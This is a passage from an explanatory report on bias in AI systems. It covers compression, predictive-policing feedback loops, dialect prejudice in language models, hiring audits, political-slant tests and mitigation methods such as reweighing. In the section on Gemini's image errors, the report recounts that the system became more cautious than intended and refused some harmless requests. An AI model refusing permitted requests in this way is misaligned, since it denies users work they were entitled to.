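Hooker and colleagues emphasise the first row and conclude that compression sacrifices rare groups to preserve overall performance. The other rows make this conclusion less clear. False negatives rose more for women, and the total error rate rose by about a quarter for both sexes. The largest disparity existed before compression, when the model missed 63% of blond men and 19% of blond women.

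Later evidence is also mixed. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that pruning half the weights of OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, more than doubled one measure of the gap between Black and Asian speakers, while the effect of quantisation depended on the method and the size of the model. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) cites two direct comparisons on language models in which pruning was also riskier than quantisation. But in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026), Wu, Semenova and colleagues compressed three language models in 11 ways and found that the models lost proportionally more of their knowledge of well-known facts than of obscure ones.

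Wu and colleagues also found that a stable average bias score could hide large shifts in opposite directions for different groups. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) describes a similar result from a study of 50 quantised models, in which up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased. An audit of the full-size model is therefore weak evidence about the compressed version that customers use.

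### Feedback from patrols to crime records

A deployed system can also affect the records from which it later learns. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and patrols then add to the records of the places they visit. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this process with coloured balls in an urn. In the simplest version, one officer covers two areas, A and B:

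1. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B.
2. Each day, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. The officer goes to A if it is red and to B if it is black.
3. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer discovers one, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Otherwise nothing changes.

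In the model, officers are unprejudiced and record crime at its true rate. The only flaw is that nobody records crime in the area the officer doesn't visit, much as a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Suppose the true rate is 10% in both areas, but past patrols have left 60 red balls and 40 black ones. A will get about 60% of the visits and therefore about 60% of the new records, which appear to confirm the old ones. A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a Beta(60, 40) distribution, so it averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. The system does not amplify the old imbalance on average, but it never detects that the two areas have the same true rate.

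Now suppose the true rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, so that a proportional split would send 52.4% of patrols to B. If the urn starts evenly balanced, B supplies 52.4% of the new balls. Once B has 60% of the balls, it supplies

(0.6 × 0.11) / (0.6 × 0.11 + 0.4 × 0.10) = 62.3%

of the new ones. B's share of the new balls is always higher than its share of the urn, so the urn keeps tilting towards B. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

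This process can take a very long time. If the police keep every record, B's count grows roughly in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1. Starting from an even split, A's count would have to multiply by about 3.5 billion before B had 90% of the balls. The process is faster when the true rates differ more or when the software discards old records.

Reports from the public also weaken the loop, because residents can phone the police regardless of where the patrols are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate, the paper's formula gives B 53.6% of the patrols, slightly above the correct 52.4%, instead of 100%.

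Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated such a loop in 2016, using police records from Oakland, California, and the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial product. According to Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac used public health data to estimate where drug users lived, then let the algorithm choose where police would look for drug crime. It kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated pattern of drug use.

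Ensign and colleagues put the same data into their urn model, comparing the neighbourhood with the most recorded incidents (609) with one chosen at random (7). Estimated drug use in the two was much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day. Splitting patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would send 61% of them to the first neighbourhood, but when the model was updated only with crimes that patrols discovered, it eventually assigned all of them there.

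There are good reasons not to treat Oakland as typical. Drug use rarely has a victim who calls the police, so records of it depend unusually heavily on patrols. Burglary records should depend on them less. The "true" rates were also estimates, and the simulated officers always followed the software, which real officers may not. Both Oakland exercises show how an algorithm behaves under stated assumptions, but they did not measure how patrols changed in a city that used it.

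Ensign and colleagues propose correcting for this by discarding some of the discovered crimes from the data. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police drop 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. This cancels the effect of the uneven patrols, and the urn settles on the true ratio. Reported crimes don't need this filter.

In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the correction brought patrols close to the right split on average, although the results remained noisy. The correction is applied to the data going into the software, so a police force could use it without access to the code. But it assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one area, discarding records at random won't remove that bias.

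### Models that learn from other models

Developers increasingly train models on the output of other models. In one common method, distillation, they train a small model to imitate a larger "teacher". According to *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026), a biased teacher passes its biases on, while an unbiased one can make the small model less biased.

Distillation does not always harm minority groups. In the Whisper study, it narrowed the gaps between accents, although it widened one gap between ethnic groups. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* cites an earlier speech study in which distillation increased gender bias but reduced age bias.

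The danger is greater when each new model is trained on the previous one's outputs, because rare cases can disappear by chance. If a group appears in 0.1% of a model's outputs and the next model is trained on 1,000 of them, there is a 37% chance that the group will be missing. For a group that appears in 10% of the outputs, the chance is practically zero. The groups at risk will often include small ethnic and linguistic minorities.

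Mixing in human data brings missing groups back, but it may not stop amplification. Suppose the share of men among cooks in each model's output is half the share in its training pictures, roughly as it was for the imSitu model. The table shows this share for each model, starting from human data in which 33% of cooks are men.

| Model | Trained only on the previous model's output | Trained on half human data, half previous output |
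|---|---|---|
| First (human data only) | 16.5% | 16.5% |
| Second | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| Third | 4.1% | 11.3% |
| Long run | 0% | 11% |

When human data is included, men's share settles at a third of the original figure rather than falling to zero. This is only arithmetic, and real models may not amplify bias by the same factor each time. Still, it suggests developers should check each group's share as well as the share of human data.

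Models may also influence the human data used to train later models. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that biased outputs shape people's decisions, which then enter the data for the next model. Hiring experiments support the first step, as participants who worked with a moderately biased system copied its racial preferences almost exactly. The experiments did not follow those decisions into the next model's training data, so they do not show that the decisions make that model more biased.

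## What do language and image models learn, and what does correction do to them?

A language model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The next word serves as the label, so the training data needs no separate record of outcomes, such as a lender's record of who repaid. Anything people regularly write about a group affects the model's predictions, whether it is a fact, a stereotype or an insult. Developers then use post-training, which is further training on examples and feedback, to make the model behave as they want. Image generators learn from captioned pictures, and their developers correct them too. Correction can remove an association between a group and a trait, but it can also hide or reverse it.

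### How word statistics become associations

Researchers measured such associations in word embeddings before today's chatbots existed. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, which an algorithm calculates from the words that tend to appear nearby. "Doctor" and "physician" appear near similar words, so they get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

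In 2017 Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan used this measure to build the Word Embedding Association Test. To find out whether a word w leans male or female, the test calculates

s(w) = (average similarity of w to male words) − (average similarity of w to female words).

If "physics" has an average similarity of 0.30 to words such as "brother" and 0.22 to words such as "sister", its score is the difference, 0.08. The test then checks whether science words as a group score higher than a comparison set by more than chance would explain. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) recounts that they did.

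*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) reports that word embeddings trained on large public collections of text consistently reproduced biases that psychologists had already measured in people. In a notorious example from another team, the embedding completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". An embedding contains only similarities between words, so it does not separate the fact that few programmers are women from the opinion that women make poor programmers.

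### Judging people by their dialect

Text can reveal a writer's race without mentioning it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, a 2024 study later published in *Nature*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested how models judge people who write in African American English. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, plus a sample of unpaired tweets. They put each tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '…' tends to be" and compared the probabilities a model gave to different next words.

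The team tested 12 versions of five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 linked the dialect most strongly to the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans directly, its top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

In hypothetical decisions, the models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose to convict in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the prompt specified first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

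Hofmann and colleagues examined the effect of correction by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with human feedback. They scored each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt shows only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the second row is too small to distinguish from chance. OpenAI also made other changes between the two models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. Still, Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. People who filter training data and rate outputs recognise and remove open racism, but few of them look for prejudice against a dialect.

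Some corrections may leave the dialect's speakers worse off. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes evidence that filters for cleaning training data remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. It also cites tests of reward models, which score a language model's outputs during post-training. These models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect, and often gave higher scores to standard English.

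The *Nature* study used models from 2023 or earlier, and its courtroom test was unrealistic because no court would decide a case on one tweet. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with three newer models, which rated tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models still rated the dialect lower on intelligence, politeness and articulation. The gap widened when they saw both versions of a tweet together, which resembles ranking job candidates more than rating tweets one at a time does.

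When Kondapally and colleagues named the dialect of a tweet that the model had to rate, the gap widened again. Hofmann and colleagues got flattering adjectives when they named African Americans, but their prompts didn't include any writing. The two findings are compatible because a model can describe a group favourably and still rate its members' writing lower.

Kondapally and colleagues also trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same score. This reduced the gap on some traits when the models rated tweets separately, but not consistently when they compared tweets side by side.

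### Stereotypes in models that pass bias tests

Standard tests often ask about stereotypes openly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that GPT-4 did well on such tests. In one benchmark, questions invite a stereotyped answer but do not contain enough information to justify any answer. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

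Bai and colleagues therefore adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group terms, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. In one example GPT-4 wrote "girl" after seven words, five of them from the arts and humanities, and "boy" after another seven, five of them from science and mathematics. The bias score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts 1:

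5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

Across eight post-trained models, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. On their scale, a score of 1 means that every pairing fits the stereotype, and random pairing averages 0. GPT-4 once paired "black" with all eight unpleasant words on its list and "white" with all eight pleasant ones.

They then tested decisions by asking GPT-4 to write profiles of a Black and a White candidate and recommend one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. It was more likely to recommend the White candidate as the executive. Asking the model to compare people seems to matter here, as it did for dialect. In an earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), the team also asked about one person at a time, and GPT-4 approved of women studying science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%.

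These tests deliberately require giving each candidate a different job, so even a person couldn't treat the candidates identically in a single trial. Over many trials, an unbiased chooser would give each job to each group equally often, but the models did not.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) were able to examine what post-training contributes more directly in *Aligned but Blind*, because Meta released versions of Llama 3 from before and after post-training that share the same original training data.

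| Llama 3 70B | No bias | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with an openly stated stereotype about "black" | 0% | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Pairs "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons | 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the open stereotype but strengthened the indirect one. Sun and colleagues think this happened because the corrected model interpreted "black" as a colour, which didn't trigger the behaviour it had learned for questions about race. When they replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure fell to 38.5%, a bias in the opposite direction. When they specified in the prompt that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6%.

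To test the explanation, the researchers recorded the internal activity that "Race: black and white" produced in a smaller Llama model, then inserted it while the model was doing the word-pairing task. Making the model represent race more clearly in this way reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

This also weakens the earlier study's most dramatic result, because a model that pairs "black" with "awful" may be responding to the colour rather than to Black people. Bai and colleagues did find a smaller bias when they used African names. But the colour explanation does not apply to their hiring test, which described the candidates as people.

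### Why résumé audits disagree

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending out pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. In a field experiment at 108 large US companies, the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for applications with White-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now run the same test on language models. Workday, which sells AI screening software, currently faces a class action over alleged discrimination.

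*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model received 24,024 pairs of candidates with Black and White names for real job postings and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview. A larger set of pairs tested for sex bias.

| | Race gap in callbacks | Sex gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 2.12 points in favour of White names | 1.92 points in favour of men |
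| Later models (2024 to 2026) | From no clear gap to 3.01 points in favour of Black names | From no clear gap to 5.80 points in favour of women |

These gaps come from a minority of cases. GPT-3.5 gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 pairs, favouring the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total. Names change the decision only for borderline candidates, so a model that selects almost everyone for interview will show a small gap however strongly names affect its decisions.

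Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, got a different result. They gave each of 2,484 résumés 12 identities and asked five older models to estimate a salary, recommend jobs and write a short assessment. Every model's average salary estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. One of the five, GPT-4o-mini, is from 2024, but in the callback audit no model from 2024 or later clearly favoured men.

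Keita and colleagues review earlier audits, whose findings are just as varied. Models that wrote hiring emails favoured White over Hispanic applicants. Three models that searched for suitable résumés favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases. A GPT model that scored about 361,000 résumés gave higher marks to women and lower marks to Black men.

Several differences between the studies could explain this:

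- **Post-training.** Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first trained models out of favouring White names, overshot, and have since moved closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this pattern, going from 2.12 points in favour of White names in 2023 to 0.61 in favour of Black names in 2024 and no clear gap in 2026. But the audit had only one model from 2023, and it did not compare any model before and after post-training.
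- **The question.** A salary estimate invites a prediction about a labour market in which women earn less, so historical bias could produce the gap. A callback is a decision about whom to favour, and developers have probably put more effort into correcting those.
- **The cues.** Keita and colleagues changed more than names. Women's résumés had phrases such as "people manager", and men's had phrases such as "technical lead". In a smaller test with identical wording, the name, title and pronouns alone raised men's estimated salaries in three of four models when the prompt described an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four when it described a senior expert. Much of the original gap was therefore a reaction to wording, like the preference of Amazon's tool for "executed" and "captured".
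- **The setting.** Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found in 2025 that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working when they added realistic details to the prompt. Black and female candidates then had interview rates up to 12 percentage points higher.
- **The response format.** *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in hiring, lending and medical triage. Asking models to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

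Chance is another possible explanation. Vohra and Ravikiran specified 36 comparisons in advance and found no reliable difference in any of them after correcting for the number of tests. An audit that tries many names, jobs and prompts without such a plan will find some gaps by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger gaps that Gao and colleagues found, because those gaps survived a similar correction.

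An employer can't learn much about its own system from somebody else's headline figure. It needs to test the model it uses, with its own prompt and the kind of résumés it receives, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model. The callback audit's results may not apply to the most capable models now on sale, because the newest model it tested dates from April 2026 and several of the 14 it tested are small, cheap versions.

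### When correction goes too far

In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms when users asked for soldiers from 1943. It also inaccurately showed America's founding fathers as people of various ethnicities. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, explained the errors the next day in a company post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong*. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become much more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. Raghavan defended the original aim because Gemini has users around the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players may well want a range of people. Google began restoring the feature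 that August.

The correction addressed a real problem, because image generators without one tend to repeat the most common pattern in their training data. In an opinion piece for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Chris Pahl observes that a request for a chief executive still mostly produces White men in suits. Google mistakenly applied the same rule to requests that left a person's appearance open and to requests that determined it. A rule that never adds variety would get the soldiers right but leave the chief executives unchanged, so a system has to distinguish between the two kinds of request to handle both well.

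Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan, Daniel Ho and Sanmi Koyejo examined this ability in language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025). They argue that most fairness tests reward a model for treating groups identically, even though some questions have different correct answers for different groups. For example, the US military draft applies to men but not to women. A model that gives the same answer for both sexes is wrong but would pass a test of equal treatment.

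The benchmark by Wang and her co-authors has about 16,000 questions in eight scenarios. Some concern facts, such as the military draft, and others concern values, such as whether an insult does more harm to one group than to another. It measures how often a model distinguishes between groups when it should, and how often the distinctions it draws are justified. Both measures are needed because a model that always distinguished between groups would score perfectly on the first. Wang and her co-authors tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias could make them worse at recognising relevant differences.

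The factual questions are the stronger part of this test because people can check the answers. The questions about values depend on a judgement about which groups deserve different treatment, so people who disagree with the benchmark's answers will reasonably dispute the scores. Even so, the results match what happened inside Llama 3, which gave more biased answers when it ignored race in an ambiguous prompt.

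### Measuring political slant

Political bias is harder to define, because there is no agreed correct answer on most contested questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles. Another model grades the responses for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political language
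- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Emotionally charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed political bias. That total includes recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

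Anthropic tests models for political bias with pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a Democratic policy and another for an essay defending the Republican alternative. A model scores lower if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that, of 1,350 pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97%, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic published the figures while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

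Both companies wrote their own standard and used their own models as graders. Anthropic also ran Claude with its usual background instructions, which include being even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without any. It acknowledges that such instructions can change the results noticeably. Anthropic did check its grading with GPT-5, and GPT-5's grades matched Claude's on 92% of individual pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed although one response was polite but did not do what the user had asked.

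Even-handedness can also conflict with accuracy. If the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, an honest model will write a stronger case for that side and may score lower for even-handedness. Anthropic also tells Claude to stay factually accurate, but a score that compares the quality of two essays cannot show whether the evidence for each side was equally good.

Other measures produce very different results. The design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races, without hedging. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT picked the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

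The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) supports that objection. In the last days before the same elections, 160 people asked election questions from their own ChatGPT accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate. When ChatGPT could use its memory of past conversations, its answers moved slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations.

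Both results can be right. When a model is forced to choose, a slight lean produces nearly the same answer every time, just as an image model that gives "woman" a 67% probability for each cook labels every cook a woman. The 97% figure shows which way GPT leans when forced to choose, but not how far, and it is weak evidence about ordinary use.

A model that is centrist in one country may look partisan in another. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, analysed about 148,000 texts by six models on issues in Sweden's election. Most models ended up near the middle of Swedish politics, which differs from the middle of American politics. Grok was the exception. Users in a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business overwhelmingly perceived popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt made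 many models seem more neutral. Asking users measures trust directly, but they may also see bias in an accurate answer they dislike.

### What should a picture of a nurse show?

Suppose a user asks for a picture of "a nurse" without specifying sex, and that 90% of nurses worldwide are women, but only 60% in the user's country. The table shows how often four separately generated pictures would all show women under different defaults.

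| Default | Chance that each picture shows a woman | Chance that all four do |
|---|---|---|
| Always show the most common case | 100% | 100% |
| Mirror the worldwide workforce | 90% | 66% |
| Follow the user's country | 60% | 13% |
| Show an even mix | 50% | 6% |

Mirroring the workforce is accurate, but two in three users would see no men and might reasonably think the system was stereotyping. It also reproduces past inequality in new pictures, the same objection that led Google to show more women in its search results for "CEO". An even mix avoids this but misrepresents the profession. That matters if the picture illustrates a report on who works in hospitals, but an even mix may be better suited to a recruitment poster.

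One possible compromise, matching pictures to the user's country, requires reliable figures for every occupation and place. It also gives users in more unequal countries more unequal pictures. The user's location may also be irrelevant, as when somebody in Sweden wants a picture of a hospital in Kenya.

In some languages, text can leave a person's gender unstated. An English story can call the nurse "they", but a French one usually has to use the masculine "infirmier" or the feminine "infirmière". A picture of a nurse's face also shows an apparent age and skin colour, and the developer faces the same choice for each. Letting users specify what they want helps those who do, but the developer still has to decide what to show everyone else.

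## Can bias be avoided, or only mitigated?

Consultants and officials often say that nobody can remove bias from AI. "You'll never solve bias," the data consultant Simon Asplen-Taylor told a London conference, according to Computer Weekly's *Mitigate AI bias rather than try to remove it, say experts* (2021). Consultants at Oliver Wyman go further in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Manage AI Bias Instead of Trying to Eliminate It*, calling fairness "mathematically impossible". NIST says only that zero risk of bias is impossible. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2022), NIST advises that mitigating the risk often works better than trying to avoid it.

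The claim that bias can only be mitigated is true for some standards and false for others. An organisation that accepts it without asking which standard applies may spend years correcting a bias it could have avoided.

### Removing the cause or offsetting the effect

Avoiding a bias means designing a system so that the bias does not arise, while mitigating it means reducing or offsetting a bias already in the data or the model. One test is whether the bias would return if the correction were removed. If a lender lowers its threshold for a group whose scores are too low, the old gap returns when the lender goes back to a single threshold. If the lender had instead obtained better records for that group, there would be no correction to remove.

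There are four main ways to avoid a bias:

- **Choose another label.** The makers of the health software that predicted medical costs did this when they added illness to what it predicted.
- **Collect the missing data.** More photographs of women fixed the smile detector.
- **Drop a use that nobody can justify.** A model may be good enough to decide who gets offered help but not who gets refused it. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a system built with Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that finds people to offer rental assistance. Signs of hardship that would count against somebody in a loan application can count in their favour there.
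- **Don't build the system.** Sophia Goldberg, a data scientist at the broadcaster Sky, told the London conference that the first question is whether a problem needs machine learning at all.

Attempts to avoid bias often succeed only in part. The new health label removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients. Deciding not to build a model avoids the model's bias, but someone still has to make the decisions and may be more biased than the model would have been.

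| Source of bias | How to avoid it | What mitigation can do |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | Change what the predictions are for, or don't make them | Equalise decisions, while the underlying inequality continues |
| Representation bias | Collect data from the missing group | Give the few existing examples more weight |
| Proxy labels | Predict a better outcome | Move a whole group's scores up or down |
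| Selective labels | Accept a random sample of people whom the old policy refused | Very little, because the outcomes are missing |
| Proxy features | Drop features that have no good justification | Penalise the model for the gaps they cause |
| Aggregation bias | Record group membership, or measure the cause of the difference | Correct each group's average error |

The third row shows why the choice matters. Suppose a hospital keeps predicting cost but lowers the threshold for Black patients. More Black patients will get extra help, but their ranking within the group won't change, so the hospital will still pick those with the highest predicted costs, who are not necessarily the sickest.

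### When bias can be removed completely

A single fairness standard is easy to satisfy. A lender that accepts everybody meets statistical parity because it has the same selection rate in each group. As Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, it also meets equalised odds, because its decisions do not depend on anything about the applicant. Such a lender would soon go bankrupt, but more useful systems can also meet either standard.

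An organisation that wants to satisfy several fairness standards at once can only mitigate bias, because some combinations are impossible to meet exactly unless the groups have the same base rate. It may still be possible to meet them approximately. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, adjusted existing models so that statistical parity, equalised odds and equal precision all held within a set tolerance on two standard datasets. They chose this method because estimating the theoretically best thresholds from data can be very sensitive to noise.

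The Oliver Wyman consultants also mean a conflict between standards when they write "mathematically impossible". They say that selecting equal numbers from each group, selecting the same share of each group and using one threshold for everybody are incompatible unless the data include equal numbers from each group. But equal numbers in the data are not enough, because with 100 men and 100 women, a single threshold selects the same share of each only if as many women as men score above it.

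Yes-or-no decisions also cannot fully meet the standard of treating similar people similarly. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) proves that any rule that accepts some people and refuses others will separate some who are almost identical. A threshold of 0.7, for example, refuses an applicant who scores 0.699 and accepts one who scores 0.701.

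No one can check for every bias, either. The Oliver Wyman consultants imagine a lender that must treat men and women equally, and disabled and non-disabled people equally. It has 25 applicants from each combination of gender and disability status, and accepts all the disabled men and all the non-disabled women. The acceptance rate is then 50% for men, women, disabled people and non-disabled people, so the lender has removed both biases it measured, but it has rejected every disabled woman.

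### Why ignoring protected characteristics fails

Hardt and his co-authors reject the most intuitive way to avoid bias, which is to withhold race, sex and other protected characteristics from the model. They call this "fairness through unawareness" and object that other features reveal the same information, as Amazon's engineers found with résumés.

Removing race from a model's inputs can do little to narrow the gap between racial groups. In an unplanned comparison, Narla (2026), *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used the records of 18,692 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam, with and without race as an input. With logistic regression, a simple and common method, the gap between racial groups in predicted pass rates was 32.9 percentage points either way. With a more complex method, it was 35.1 points with race and 34.2 without.

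Ignoring race guarantees that two people whose other details are identical will get the same decision, which will satisfy people who think fairness requires nothing more. But it does not guarantee anything about the gap between groups, and it can prevent a model from correcting for a medical test that means different things in different groups. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) likewise warns that removing demographic information can create new bias.

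Ignoring protected characteristics also makes bias harder to detect. An auditor can't compare error rates by race without knowing people's race. A company that has never recorded it cannot show that its model is fair, and may assume there is no bias because it has found none.

Corrections differ in how much data on group membership they need. Reweighing uses it only in the training data, whereas applying separate thresholds to each group requires it for every new applicant. Hardt and his co-authors note that a lender can calculate the thresholds from aggregate statistics, which helps to protect privacy. The law restricts both collecting data on group membership and using it in decisions.

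Group labels are also crude. Charlie Beveridge, who advises start-ups on AI, objected at the London conference that most tools treat everybody in a protected group as if their experiences were the same. More detail about each person's circumstances might reduce that problem, but would require collecting even more personal data.

### Reweighing the training data

Developers can correct the data before training, the model during training or its outputs afterwards. According to Ferrara, correcting the data works with almost any kind of model but gives weak guarantees about accuracy; correcting the model during training usually achieves the best balance of accuracy and fairness; and correcting the outputs avoids the cost of retraining. An organisation that buys its model from a supplier may only be able to change the outputs.

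Reweighing, proposed by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, is a popular way to correct data, and Amsterdam used it on a model that flagged welfare applications. It leaves every record as it is but makes some count for more in training. The weight of each record is

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is how common this combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is.

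Suppose an employer considered 50 men and hired 30, and considered 50 women and hired 10. Half of the candidates were men and 40% of all candidates were hired, so if hiring were independent of sex, hired men would make up 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the records. They actually make up 30%, so each hired man's record gets a weight of 0.20/0.30 = 0.67.

| | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
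| Men, hired | 30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, rejected | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Women, hired | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Women, rejected | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |

Both weighted hiring rates are now 20/50, or 40%. During training, a mistake about a woman who was hired counts three times as much as a mistake about a man who was hired.

Equal rates in the training data do not guarantee equal rates in the predictions. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighting on simulated medical data and found that it only about halved the gap between groups in the share of people flagged.

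They also found that reweighing could harm a minority. In one set of simulations with accurate labels, 20% of people belonged to a minority in which 13.5% had the condition, compared with 10% of the majority. Before reweighing, the model missed 30.7% of the minority's cases. Afterwards it missed 36.8%, or about 82 more cases for every 10,000 members of the group. The gap in false negative rates between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more of the minority's cases. An auditor who looked only at the gap might have called this a success, and overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so checking it would not have revealed the harm.

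This happens because reweighing pulls each group's predictions towards the overall average. In this simulation, the average was 10.7%, close to the majority's rate because the majority was four times as large. The minority's predictions therefore had further to move. Under Ionescu and colleagues' formula, a minority patient with a true risk of 55% would get a score of about 48%, below the 50% threshold.

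The same pull can help if the labels are wrong. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors are less likely to screen for in women from ethnic minorities. If the records undercount those women's cases, reweighing will raise their predicted risk, which may bring it closer to the truth. The formula is the same whether the labels are right or wrong, so a hospital can't use it to find out which is the case.

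*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared the standard weights with equal weights on 11 real datasets and found no significant difference in the trade-offs they offered between fairness and predictive performance. Searching through 1,000 sets of weights for each model beat both alternatives on 10 of the datasets when the aims were accuracy and statistical parity, but on only two when the aims were accuracy and similar false negative rates.

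### Adding fairness to the training objective

A developer can also change what training tries to achieve. Instead of minimising error alone, the model minimises

error + λ × gap,

where the gap is a measure such as the difference in selection rates, and λ (lambda) is a number that the developer chooses. Suppose training could produce either of two models:

| | Error rate | Gap in selection rates | Total when λ = 0 | Total when λ = 0.2 |
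|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 20 points | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Model 2 | 12% | 5 points | 0.12 | 0.13 |

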